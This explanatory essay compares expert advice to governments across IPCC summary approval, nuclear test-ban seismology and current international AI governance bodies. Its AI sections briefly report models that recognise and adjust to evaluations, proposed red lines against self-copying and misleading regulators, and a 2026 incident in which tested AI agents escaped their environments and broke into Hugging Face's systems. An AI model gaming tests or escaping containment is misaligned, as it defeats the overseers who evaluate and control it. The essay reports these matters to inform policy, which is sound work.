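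This procedure applies only to the summary. Governments accept the full chapters without negotiating the text.

### What changed between the draft and the approved text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares drafts with approved texts for eight summaries from two assessments. All eight got longer, by 17 to 53 percent, so government involvement doesn't usually shorten the summaries. But adding caveats also makes a text longer, so the word counts don't show whether the findings became weaker.

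The researchers also sorted the 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts by purpose. The summary's authors had made 598 of them before the approval meeting, in response to written comments, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The other 288 were made at the meeting and more often concerned policy relevance, emphasis and the choice of examples. Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that produced the summary, so the team was partly judging its own work. Their counts are still the best available, and they reported the cases where the text shrank.

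| Passage in a summary from 2013 or 2014 | Words in the draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 |
| Short-term variation and the apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Global economic cost of climate impacts | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the climate convention's aim of avoiding dangerous interference | 156 | 0 |

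The worst losses came in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates from 107 countries met to approve the summary on mitigation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft showed greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by region or income. By Mach and colleagues' count, ten panels and three figures of this kind were removed. Governments also argued over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, had worked.

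Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement of 2015, and the central dispute was who should cut emissions and who should pay. Bayer and Crippa think some governments very likely feared that a graph sorting countries by income would set a precedent for new obligations. Several authors complained afterwards that governments had produced a summary by policymakers rather than for them. Other authors, including the Indian scholar Navroz Dubash, pointed out that the way a graph groups countries is itself a political choice. That is a fair point about the income groups, but it would have justified adding a second grouping as much as deleting the first. The full report kept the data.

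*Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021) follows the last summary of that assessment, which governments approved in Copenhagen later in 2014, and describes it as a layering of compromises from different stages of the work. Governments and authors agreed on the document as a whole, as long as each could find their own view somewhere in it. The summary's sentences therefore do not all reflect an equally firm consensus.

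### Whose comments the authors accepted

Before governments met to approve the 2022 summary on mitigation, they sent 4,954 written comments on the draft. Crippa and Bayer found that authors changed the text in response to 31 percent of the comments and deleted something in response to 8 percent.

The researchers see this as substantial political influence because they take the draft to represent what the science says. But many comments improved the draft. The United States asked why solar and onshore wind had similar capacity in 2020 when wind supplied twice the share of electricity. The authors added that a wind turbine produces about twice as much electricity as solar panels of the same capacity. They made no change when Saudi Arabia called a projection of warming under current policies "policy prescriptive" and asked for a rewrite.

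More worryingly, authors were more likely to accept comments from their own governments. British academics made up 12 percent of the authors responsible for a paragraph on energy demand, and by the study's estimate this raised the chance that a British comment on it would succeed by about nine percentage points. The pattern was strongest for academics and weak for authors who worked for ministries or companies, so direct orders from governments are an unlikely cause. Crippa and Bayer suggest that academics hope for appointments and research money at home.

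The researchers' own experiment gives reason for caution. They showed invented comments to 167 IPCC authors and varied which government had supposedly sent them. Academics showed no preference for their home country, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The original pattern could also have a more innocent explanation: a ministry might ask its national experts for help before it comments, and so submit points they already agree with. Either way, countries with many scientists have an advantage, which weakens the claim that government review makes the report fair to everyone.

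### Scientists can stop an error but not an omission

Defenders of line-by-line approval say scientists keep control over accuracy. In practice, governments can't change a statement without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if they did. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

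This protection is limited. The Berlin deletions show that authors have much less power to keep a true sentence that governments agree to remove than to refuse a false one. A threat to resign works only if authors rarely use it. De Pryck also describes authors checking the draft for governments' "red lines" before the meeting, which can lead them to censor themselves, though some keep a contested finding and fight for it.

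The other defence is that governments can't later disown what they have approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN climate summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the report's contents. The defence broadly holds for talks under the UN climate convention, where delegates seldom reopen the basic science. But in 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming and had a statement added to the minutes that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. Approval didn't stop these governments from rejecting the science, though it made doing so embarrassing and they had to do it in public.

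### Three years without a timetable

Governments also control when the IPCC's next reports come out, and they have failed to agree on a timetable at six meetings in a row since early 2024. They settled the timetable for the two previous assessments with little difficulty, according to IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan*.

The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The next one ends in late 2028 and will inform new national targets. Many governments want all three reports finished by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa.

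Opponents of a 2028 deadline say that developing countries need more time to review the drafts, so the delay may not be plain obstruction, although an envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty". Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline would leave them less than three years. Most summary authors come from a small number of countries, and a rushed review would probably make the reports less legitimate in Cash and colleagues' sense. Bomzan also reports that the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Only the report on physical science would be ready by then, even under the two fastest options discussed in Addis Ababa.

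Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that supports the earlier date, warned that a delay past the stocktake would leave room for material that had not gone through the IPCC's review.

Some governments then objected to budgets that seemed to favour one timetable. Without a budget, the secretariat could not have paid for authors' meetings in 2027. Governments met online in early December 2026 and agreed on a partial budget. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to.

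Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments put off the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, at least one report will not be ready in time for the stocktake.

Critics of government involvement can reasonably cite this dispute, but it is a different problem from governments editing summaries. Governments could keep the right to approve the text and give up control of the schedule. The ozone treaty, for example, sets the interval between assessments, so nobody can delay a report by refusing to schedule it.

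### When involvement helps

Government involvement seems to help most when governments choose the questions and comment on drafts in writing, while the authors remain free to say no. Most of the gains in clarity and rigour in the 2014 impacts summary came that way. Involvement does the most damage when a sentence could affect who has to cut emissions or pay in an ongoing negotiation. De Pryck and Hughes's *Intergovernmental Expert Organizations as pre-negotiation sites* describes growing evidence that such sentences are the most controversial, and that governments often remove them or make them ambiguous.

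A panel could therefore keep the written comments and drop the line-by-line meeting. But authors may take the comments seriously only because the same governments can delay the summary a few weeks later. Governments might also send junior staff, or nobody, to review a text they could not block. No climate assessment has compared review with and without the meeting, so both concerns remain guesses.

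### Has approval led to binding duties?

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* claims that IPCC findings have informed every major climate agreement since 1992. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, also ties IPCC reports closely to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The findings certainly got governments' attention, and it is hard to imagine either treaty without them. But governments arrived at the Kyoto Protocol's binding limits on industrial countries by bargaining, and no IPCC summary had recommended those limits. The Paris Agreement requires governments to submit national targets but not to meet them.

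Governments sometimes influenced what experts studied. Hughes points out that few scientists had studied a limit of 1.5°C before governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement. Governments then asked the IPCC for a report on it, and the report gave scientific backing to a goal they had already chosen.

The IPCC text that became binding was usually not text that governments had approved line by line. For example, a box in a chapter of the 2007 mitigation report set out how far developed and developing countries might have to cut their emissions. The range for developed countries was a cut of 25 to 40 percent by 2020. Negotiators discussed the box at a conference in Bali that year and, by Hughes's account, eventually rejected the approach. But in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the range when it upheld an order, won by the Dutch campaign group Urgenda, that the state cut emissions by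 at least 25 percent. The judges also noted how widely governments had accepted the range, so political endorsement mattered, although it came after the scientists had published the number.

The clearest duty is in Article 13 of the Paris Agreement, which requires each country to report its emissions using methods that the IPCC has accepted and the parties have agreed on. These methods fill long technical manuals, which governments accept without arguing over each sentence. The summaries that governments approve line by line have mostly given them shared wording. The ozone panels' reports don't go through line-by-line approval, but they led to binding cuts because, under the treaty, they go to a meeting that can change the limits.

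## Can experts prepare an agreement while governments are deadlocked?

The IPCC's emissions manuals became binding because governments had a treaty to use them in. Seismologists have twice tried to do similar work before a treaty existed, while governments were deadlocked over a nuclear test ban. In 1958 experts from East and West reached agreement in under eight weeks, but by the end of 1959 they were accusing each other of distorting the data. The second attempt began in 1976, lasted 20 years and supplied much of the monitoring system in the 1996 treaty.

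Both attempts depended on seismology because a deep underground explosion shakes the ground but releases no fallout to collect. Thousands of earthquakes also shake the ground every year, so seismologists have to tell explosions from earthquakes.

### Eight weeks in Geneva, 1958

The United States wanted a working system of checks before it agreed to any test ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the checks. Nikita Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political question, but he accepted in May. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets regarded the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans regarded them as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

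Four Western and four Eastern countries took part in the Conference of Experts, which met from 1 July to 21 August. The number of monitoring stations depended on the smallest explosion they had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The Americans calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides recommended his system. It would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to visit, and the experts did not settle who could order an inspection.

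The experts bargained over their report, although it reads as a purely technical document. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, that the Soviets resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, apparently because they feared spying. After several weeks they accepted flights over a country's territory in that country's own planes, with foreign observers on board.

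The seismic estimates were less well supported than the rest because the experts had records of only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

### The same data, two answers

Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958. The United States had just set off several more underground explosions, and the following January its negotiators told the Soviets that the new records showed Penney's network would reach 90 percent only for explosions of about 20 kilotons. Reaching 90 percent at five kilotons would require far more stations.

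In November 1959 both governments sent experts back to Geneva to examine the new records. The experts disagreed about how an explosion's size in kilotons relates to its seismic magnitude. Barth reconstructed the dispute from the verbatim records in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

| | Experts in 1958 | Americans in 1959 | Soviets in 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitted to the new tests | – | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
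| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | – | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year above that magnitude | 10,000 | 25,000 | 7,400, then 3,000 |

The logarithm of one is zero, so for a one-kiloton explosion the formulas differ by 0.55 in magnitude. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so that difference means about three and a half times as many earthquakes to tell apart from a bomb. This accounts for the gap between 25,000 and 7,400.

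The Soviets derived their formula by leaving out the smaller explosions and recalculating some magnitudes. They also wanted to exclude stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the signal. The Americans called this distorting the numbers, but the weak zone is real, and Richards and Zavales count the objection among the more substantive ones.

The Americans also presented a theory that a bomb in a large enough cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would study how to cheat on one. But Hans Bethe, one of the two physicists who presented the theory, was a prominent supporter of arms control. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but found no sign in the records that either government had told its experts to disagree. Honest experts can choose the interpretation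 that suits their own side when there are so few measurements.

The experts of 1958 were closer to the truth than the people who later corrected them. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the real number was about zero.

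Better numbers might not have saved the treaty, since the two sides also disagreed about how many inspections to allow. In 1961 the Americans wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

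The failure did lead the US Defense Department to increase funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, and by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as American officials had demanded in 1963. A complete ban still took almost another 30 years, so inadequate monitoring can't have been the only obstacle.

### A standing group and three trials

In July 1973 seismologists met again in Geneva, this time under the body where governments negotiated arms control, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament. Console, an Italian seismologist who attended, writes in *The GSE Story* (2025) that two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would lead nowhere. Sweden proposed a permanent group instead, and on 22 July 1976 the negotiating body created the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments appointed its members (Husebye and Ringdal, 1978).

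The Group had to specify a network of stations, the communications between them and the centres that would process their data, without having to judge whether the system would be good enough for a treaty. Its first report, in March 1978, proposed more than 50 stations that would exchange readings over the world's weather-data network. The treaty's monitoring system still follows that basic design.

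The Group first tested its ideas on a large scale in 1984. Stations sent only summary readings, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was.

The second test ran at full scale from 22 April to 9 June 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries. Stations now also sent recordings of the ground shaking, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed the data. The communications worked well, but the Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported many faults. About half the stations were in or near Europe, and coverage of Africa and South America was sparse. Roughly 20 percent of the reported signals arrived late, and analysts could match fewer than half of the reported signals to an event. All four centres reported only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins.

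For the third trial, the Group used one data centre, in Arlington, Virginia, which avoided the problem of reconciling four sets of results. The trial began at full scale on 1 January 1995. Sixty countries took part, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). In the trial's second year, 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations were supplying data. By the time the trial ended in February 2000, the centre had catalogued 99,212 events. The treaty's organisation took over the centre's software.

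### What the negotiators took from the experts

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and the end of the Cold War made a complete ban possible. Governments negotiated the ban at the Conference on Disarmament from 1994 to 1996. They had decided in December 1993 to take the Group's work into account, and in March 1994 the Group presented the plan for the third trial. Negotiators saw that they could use the data centre's design directly in the treaty.

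The treaty lists 50 primary seismic stations, most of them from the trial, and 120 auxiliary stations, nearly all of which the Group had proposed. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, gives this account in a history of the Norwegian institute where all three worked. Politics still affected the list. Russia complained that the network watched its Arctic test site more closely than the American one in Nevada, so negotiators added a group of instruments about 250 kilometres from the Nevada site.

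Ringdal was the Group's scientific secretary for all 20 years, so he knows what happened but has an interest in presenting its work as important. The treaty offers a check on his account, because it also includes 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that detect low-frequency sound and 11 that detect sound under water. Countries had shared little knowledge of these methods before the negotiations, and no group had spent two decades on them. The negotiators' experts had to build a common understanding during the talks, yet they agreed on all three networks in about two years.

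Long preparation was therefore not strictly necessary, though the seismic network gave the other three a model to copy. Negotiators also considered satellites but left them out, partly because a dedicated system was too expensive and partly because few countries had shared what they knew. The Group probably made the treaty quicker and cheaper to design and its monitoring more reliable, but it did not produce the political change that allowed negotiations to start.

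### Why the second attempt lasted

Because the Group had a standing mandate, it could keep working through years when governments had little or no interest in a treaty. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) calls it the only multilateral dialogue on disarmament still going during the Cold War. VERTIC, a British non-profit, was then exploring a similar group for nuclear disarmament, so it had a reason to stress the Group's success. The Group's link to a negotiating body also gave governments a reason to pay for stations, and meant that the people who received its reports later wrote the treaty.

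Governments appointed the Group's scientists, which helps to explain how its results reached the negotiators. Many members joined the expert team that advised the negotiators, and could say from experience which stations worked. Government appointment can't explain why the Group held together, because governments had also chosen the experts in 1958 and 1959.

The trials changed what the scientists argued about. In 1959 all the evidence came from a few American explosions, and conceding a point about the data weakened one side's case for or against a treaty. The Group worked mainly with earthquakes, which belonged to no country and revealed no weapons secrets. Its members could report a failure and fix it in the next trial.

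They also avoided the most contentious question, how to tell explosions from earthquakes. It had divided the experts in 1959, and 15 years into its work the Group reported that it had "not yet" addressed the subject. Under the treaty, the international data centre locates events and can filter out those that look natural, but governments decide whether one was a bomb. An inspection needs 30 votes on a council of 51 states. This is less than a full technical answer, but it may be wise because, as Richards and Zavales explain, judging whether monitoring is good enough is ultimately a political question, and experts who try to answer it get drawn into the politics.

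### An agreed treaty that isn't in force

In August 1996 India and Iran blocked the finished text at the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions.

That got around one veto but left another, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. By September 2025 it had 187 signatories, according to the CTBTO (2025), the organisation preparing for its entry into force. But the United States and China have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which led APLN (2024), a nuclear policy network in the Asia-Pacific, to ask how the treaty could keep its momentum. In June 2026 the CTBTO Youth Group (2026) still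 described entry into force as a future event.

The experts' work made it into an agreed treaty text and perhaps changed behaviour, but the treaty's ban has not become legally binding. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and only a handful afterwards. The monitoring system already operates provisionally, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

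### Joint tests by government AI institutes

Governments are divided over AI too. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, while the United States was expanding its own supply-chain group, with 24 signatories. Meanwhile, experts have started several projects that resemble parts of the history of the test ban.

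Joint tests by government AI institutes are the closest equivalent to the Group's trials. Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a network of institutes first met that November in San Francisco. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

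The network's first three exercises became steadily more ambitious:

- In November 2024 institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on general knowledge, on inventing facts that were not in a supplied text, and on its use of several languages.
- In early 2025 they put more than 6,000 prompts to two models in ten languages. The network's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and that using an AI model to grade the answers was not equally reliable in all of them.
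- Later in 2025 they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, for leaking sensitive information, assisting fraud and cyberattack skills. The institutes concentrated on how to run such tests, because the methods were still immature.

Like the seismologists, the institutes learned how much results depend on who measures and how. They are also government bodies, so their findings can go directly to ministries. But no negotiating body has asked for the work or is waiting for the next trial, and there is no public sign that anyone drafting an international rule has used the results.

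### Dialogues that include Chinese scientists

In April 2025, Singapore's government convened more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries, including people from leading American and Chinese institutions. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) builds on the *International AI Safety Report*. It divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It also argues that rival companies and countries have a shared interest in some of this work, such as methods for verifying what others are doing, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. But a research agenda contains little that negotiators can adopt. Its most likely users are research funders, and no intergovernmental negotiation is known to have used it.

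The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced statements much closer to rules. Senior scientists from China and the West started these meetings in October 2023, without a mandate from any government. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They also proposed that no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called on governments to agree on verifiable red lines.

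Some participants advise their governments, so these ideas may well have reached officials, though this is hard to prove. After the two countries' presidents met in November 2026, the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", which closely resembles the scientists' statements. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative had used nearly the same words in October 2023, the month of the first dialogue, so Chinese officials could have been repeating their own earlier language.

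### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The official contacts have the strongest mandate because it comes from the two presidents. American and Chinese officials first met specifically about AI in Geneva in May 2024 and published no joint text. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

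The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither side's written statement after the talks included this agreement.

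Experts could probably help soonest with the incident channel. To use it, the two governments would have to decide what counts as an incident. A cyberattack by an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control might qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that leaves its test environment and harms nobody would. They would also have to decide how quickly to report incidents and how to share evidence without revealing company secrets. Seismologists settled similar details about data formats and deadlines years before any treaty needed them.

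| Effort | Who gave the mandate | Repeated joint trials | United States and China both involved | Known use by negotiators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | The negotiating body | Yes | Yes, with China joining in the 1980s | Yes, in the 1996 treaty |
| Tests by AI institutes | Governments at a summit | Yes | No | None |
| Singapore Consensus | One host government | No | Yes, through individuals | None |
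| International Dialogues | The scientists themselves | No | Yes, through individuals | None traceable |
| Official talks of 2026 | The two presidents | None announced | Yes | They are a negotiation |

Only one of these AI efforts has trials, and it does not include China, though others do. The Group had both trials and Chinese participation for its last decade.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

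*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect, and developed by private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Seismologists knew what to look for because a test ban prohibits explosions, which send waves through the Earth that other countries can record without entering a government's laboratories. When a company trains a model that can deceive its users, there is no comparable signal for other countries to record, and governments haven't agreed on what they would prohibit. The Beijing red lines are one attempt to define this, but measuring whether a model can "mislead" a regulator is far harder than detecting an explosion.

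Governments also owned the bombs and most of the seismic stations, whereas AI institutes depend on companies for access to the newest models. Tanner and colleagues report that the American system set up in June 2026 is voluntary and gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, has no real equivalent in nuclear testing. A government could try to hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in an underground cavity, but the bomb didn't behave differently when a seismometer was nearby. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that because recent models detect tests and adjust to them, even full access to a model's internal data does not solve the problem. A network of AI institutes could therefore get consistent results and still be wrong.

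AI also changes faster, but this may be less of a problem for reporting procedures than for individual tests. Companies replace models every few months, so nobody can spend 20 years on a test that may quickly become obsolete. The Group kept its 1978 design when it moved from telex messages to satellite links because the design specified who sends what to whom, not just the equipment. AI experts could design reporting procedures that last in the same way.

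AI experts could practise on open-weight models, which anyone can download, as the seismologists did on earthquakes. American and Chinese institutes could both test these models without exposing secrets, and the existing network has already practised on several. However, they are a less convincing substitute than earthquakes, which send out the same kinds of waves as a bomb, because a published model may lack the abilities that make an unreleased one dangerous.

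## How do the UN's AI panel and AI dialogue work together?

The UN AI Panel presents its findings to governments every year at the UN AI Dialogue, but governments don't negotiate rules there. In 2027 they are due to try for the first time to agree on priorities, and a finding could then enter a text that all of them have accepted. The panel is closer to rule-making than the AI institutes, whose results no negotiators are waiting for. It is further away than the seismologists who prepared the test ban, because they reported to the body that later negotiated it.

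### What the resolution requires at each step

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, created both bodies. The table shows how a finding is handled under the resolution's paragraphs.

| Step | Paragraph | What happens | Response required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 1(a) | The 40 members write one report a year, and thematic briefs if they think them necessary | None |
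| Updates | 1(d) | The Panel's co-chairs hear views in the General Assembly up to twice a year | None, though governments may comment |
| Presentation | 1(e) and 5 | The Panel presents its report at a Dialogue of up to two days | None |
| Summary | 7 | The Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary | None, and they need not mention the report |
| Consultations | 8 | The 2027 co-chairs consult governments "to agree on common understandings" | The co-chairs must take earlier summaries into account, but not the report itself |
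| Review | 8 and 12 | Governments review the Global Digital Compact, with the common understandings as an input | None |

The Assembly gave its most specific instruction about using the Panel's work in paragraph 9, on capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the computers, data or skills to use AI. It encouraged UN agencies to consider the contributions of the Panel and the Dialogue when they do this work. The resolution has no similar instruction for findings about unsafe models.

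A finding included in the common understandings would reach the stage of wording. The resolution sets no rule for how governments decide on these understandings, but UN consultations of this kind usually work by consensus, so one government could probably keep a finding out without giving a reason.

New findings may also come too late to inform governments' priorities. The Panel will present its next annual report at the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027. If the co-chairs finish their consultations before then, governments will have agreed on their priorities without hearing the report. The resolution doesn't specify whether the consultations should come before or after the meeting.

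The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the Compact review to September 2027, but the resolution places it only within the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens that September and lasts a year. Governments may also decide at the review whether the Panel and the Dialogue will continue. The Panel's first members serve three-year terms ending in early 2029, so they will still be in office during the review. This gives them some reason to avoid offending governments.

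Both bodies are limited to non-military AI. A hospital and an army can use the same model. The Panel could report that such a model deceives its users, but it could not assess what this would mean in a weapons system. The Panel also cannot address human control over military decisions, a subject of the US-China talks.

### A vote on forty experts

The Secretary-General recommended the Panel's members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to IT-Online. Members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who jointly won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

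The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025 but had to vote on the Panel's members in February 2026. It appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

This is a weak objection to the Panel itself, which cannot recommend rules. It is a stronger objection to what could follow, since under paragraph 8 governments are to look for common ground on the priorities of international AI governance. Two Americans sit on the Panel despite their government's vote, because they don't represent the government. But the United States can easily answer any finding it dislikes by pointing to its vote, and most of the companies with the strongest models are American.

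### Two days in Geneva

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and had less than four months to write its *Preliminary Report*, which came out on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. The report's central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

By then the organisers had chosen the themes of the meeting. They had grouped the seven subjects listed in the resolution into four clusters, one of them on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. ITU writes that the Dialogue addressed the Panel's findings through these clusters. Speakers could raise a finding under one of the clusters, but the report had no influence on how the clusters were chosen.

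More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, took part in the dialogue in Geneva, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. Giving each of the 163 delegations three minutes to speak would have taken more than eight hours of a two-day programme that also included panels and thematic discussions, so most detailed proposals had to be made in writing. The organisers received more than 1,500 submissions, over half from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

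Governments mostly agreed about access. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, one of whom spoke at a side event, examined the official statements and found one recurring theme that might produce commitments, which was that every country should have access to AI technology and the capacity to govern it. Many participants called for some coordination of rules, but their statements contained very little about where governments could work to stop AI from threatening peace or security.

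At the session on safe AI, co-lead Rebecca Finlay recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed the need for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify them, according to a UN transcript. Campaigners went further in CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, asking the co-chairs to include "red lines" in the summary, such as bans on manipulative AI design, social scoring and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They also wanted a ban on lethal uses of AI, although the Dialogue has no mandate to discuss military uses.

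The Panel proposed none of this. It describes its mandate as "strictly scientific", so the governments in Geneva had a warning but no proposal from the Panel to accept or reject.

### What the co-chairs recorded

The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Under the resolution, the co-chairs were asked to write the summary and governments did not have to approve it, so the co-chairs had considerable freedom to decide what the meeting had shown.

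*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from UN ODET, the UN office that deals with digital technology, sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs identified. Of the Panel's findings, those on inequality were best reflected in what the co-chairs wrote. When the Panel's report came out, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, and called these realities "impossible to set aside", the United Nations reported. The co-chairs wrote that divides in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and they called for sustained investment.

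The Dialogue took a milder position on risk than the Panel had. Its first area of convergence is that AI holds great promise, provided that its opportunities "are weighed against its risks". This wording calls for a balance, whereas the Panel had warned that safeguards were already falling behind.

The list of convergences omits the gap between safeguards and capabilities, the Panel's point that clear evidence may come too late to act on, and the common baselines and verification methods that Guterres wanted. The most specific protection it mentions is for children.

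A subject missing from the list of agreements may still have been discussed, and the co-chairs also acknowledged that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Some governments may have doubted the Panel's warning, or they may equally have accepted it and disagreed about what to do. It's impossible to tell which from the list, but the second would give negotiators a much better starting point.

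The co-chairs listed respect for human rights as their third area of convergence, although some governments had not mentioned it in their statements. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and no mention of human rights in Japan's or Türkiye's. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did refer to human rights law. The omissions don't imply opposition, and all governments had accepted human rights as a subject for the Dialogue when they adopted the resolution. Still, if the co-chairs could record convergence on human rights despite these omissions, they probably could have said something about safeguards too.

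### The first brief reaches the Security Council

The Panel's second publication had a shorter route to ministers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Panel published a thematic brief on the incident about two months later, on 21 September (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). No government had to request or approve the brief, and the Panel released it unedited while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly.

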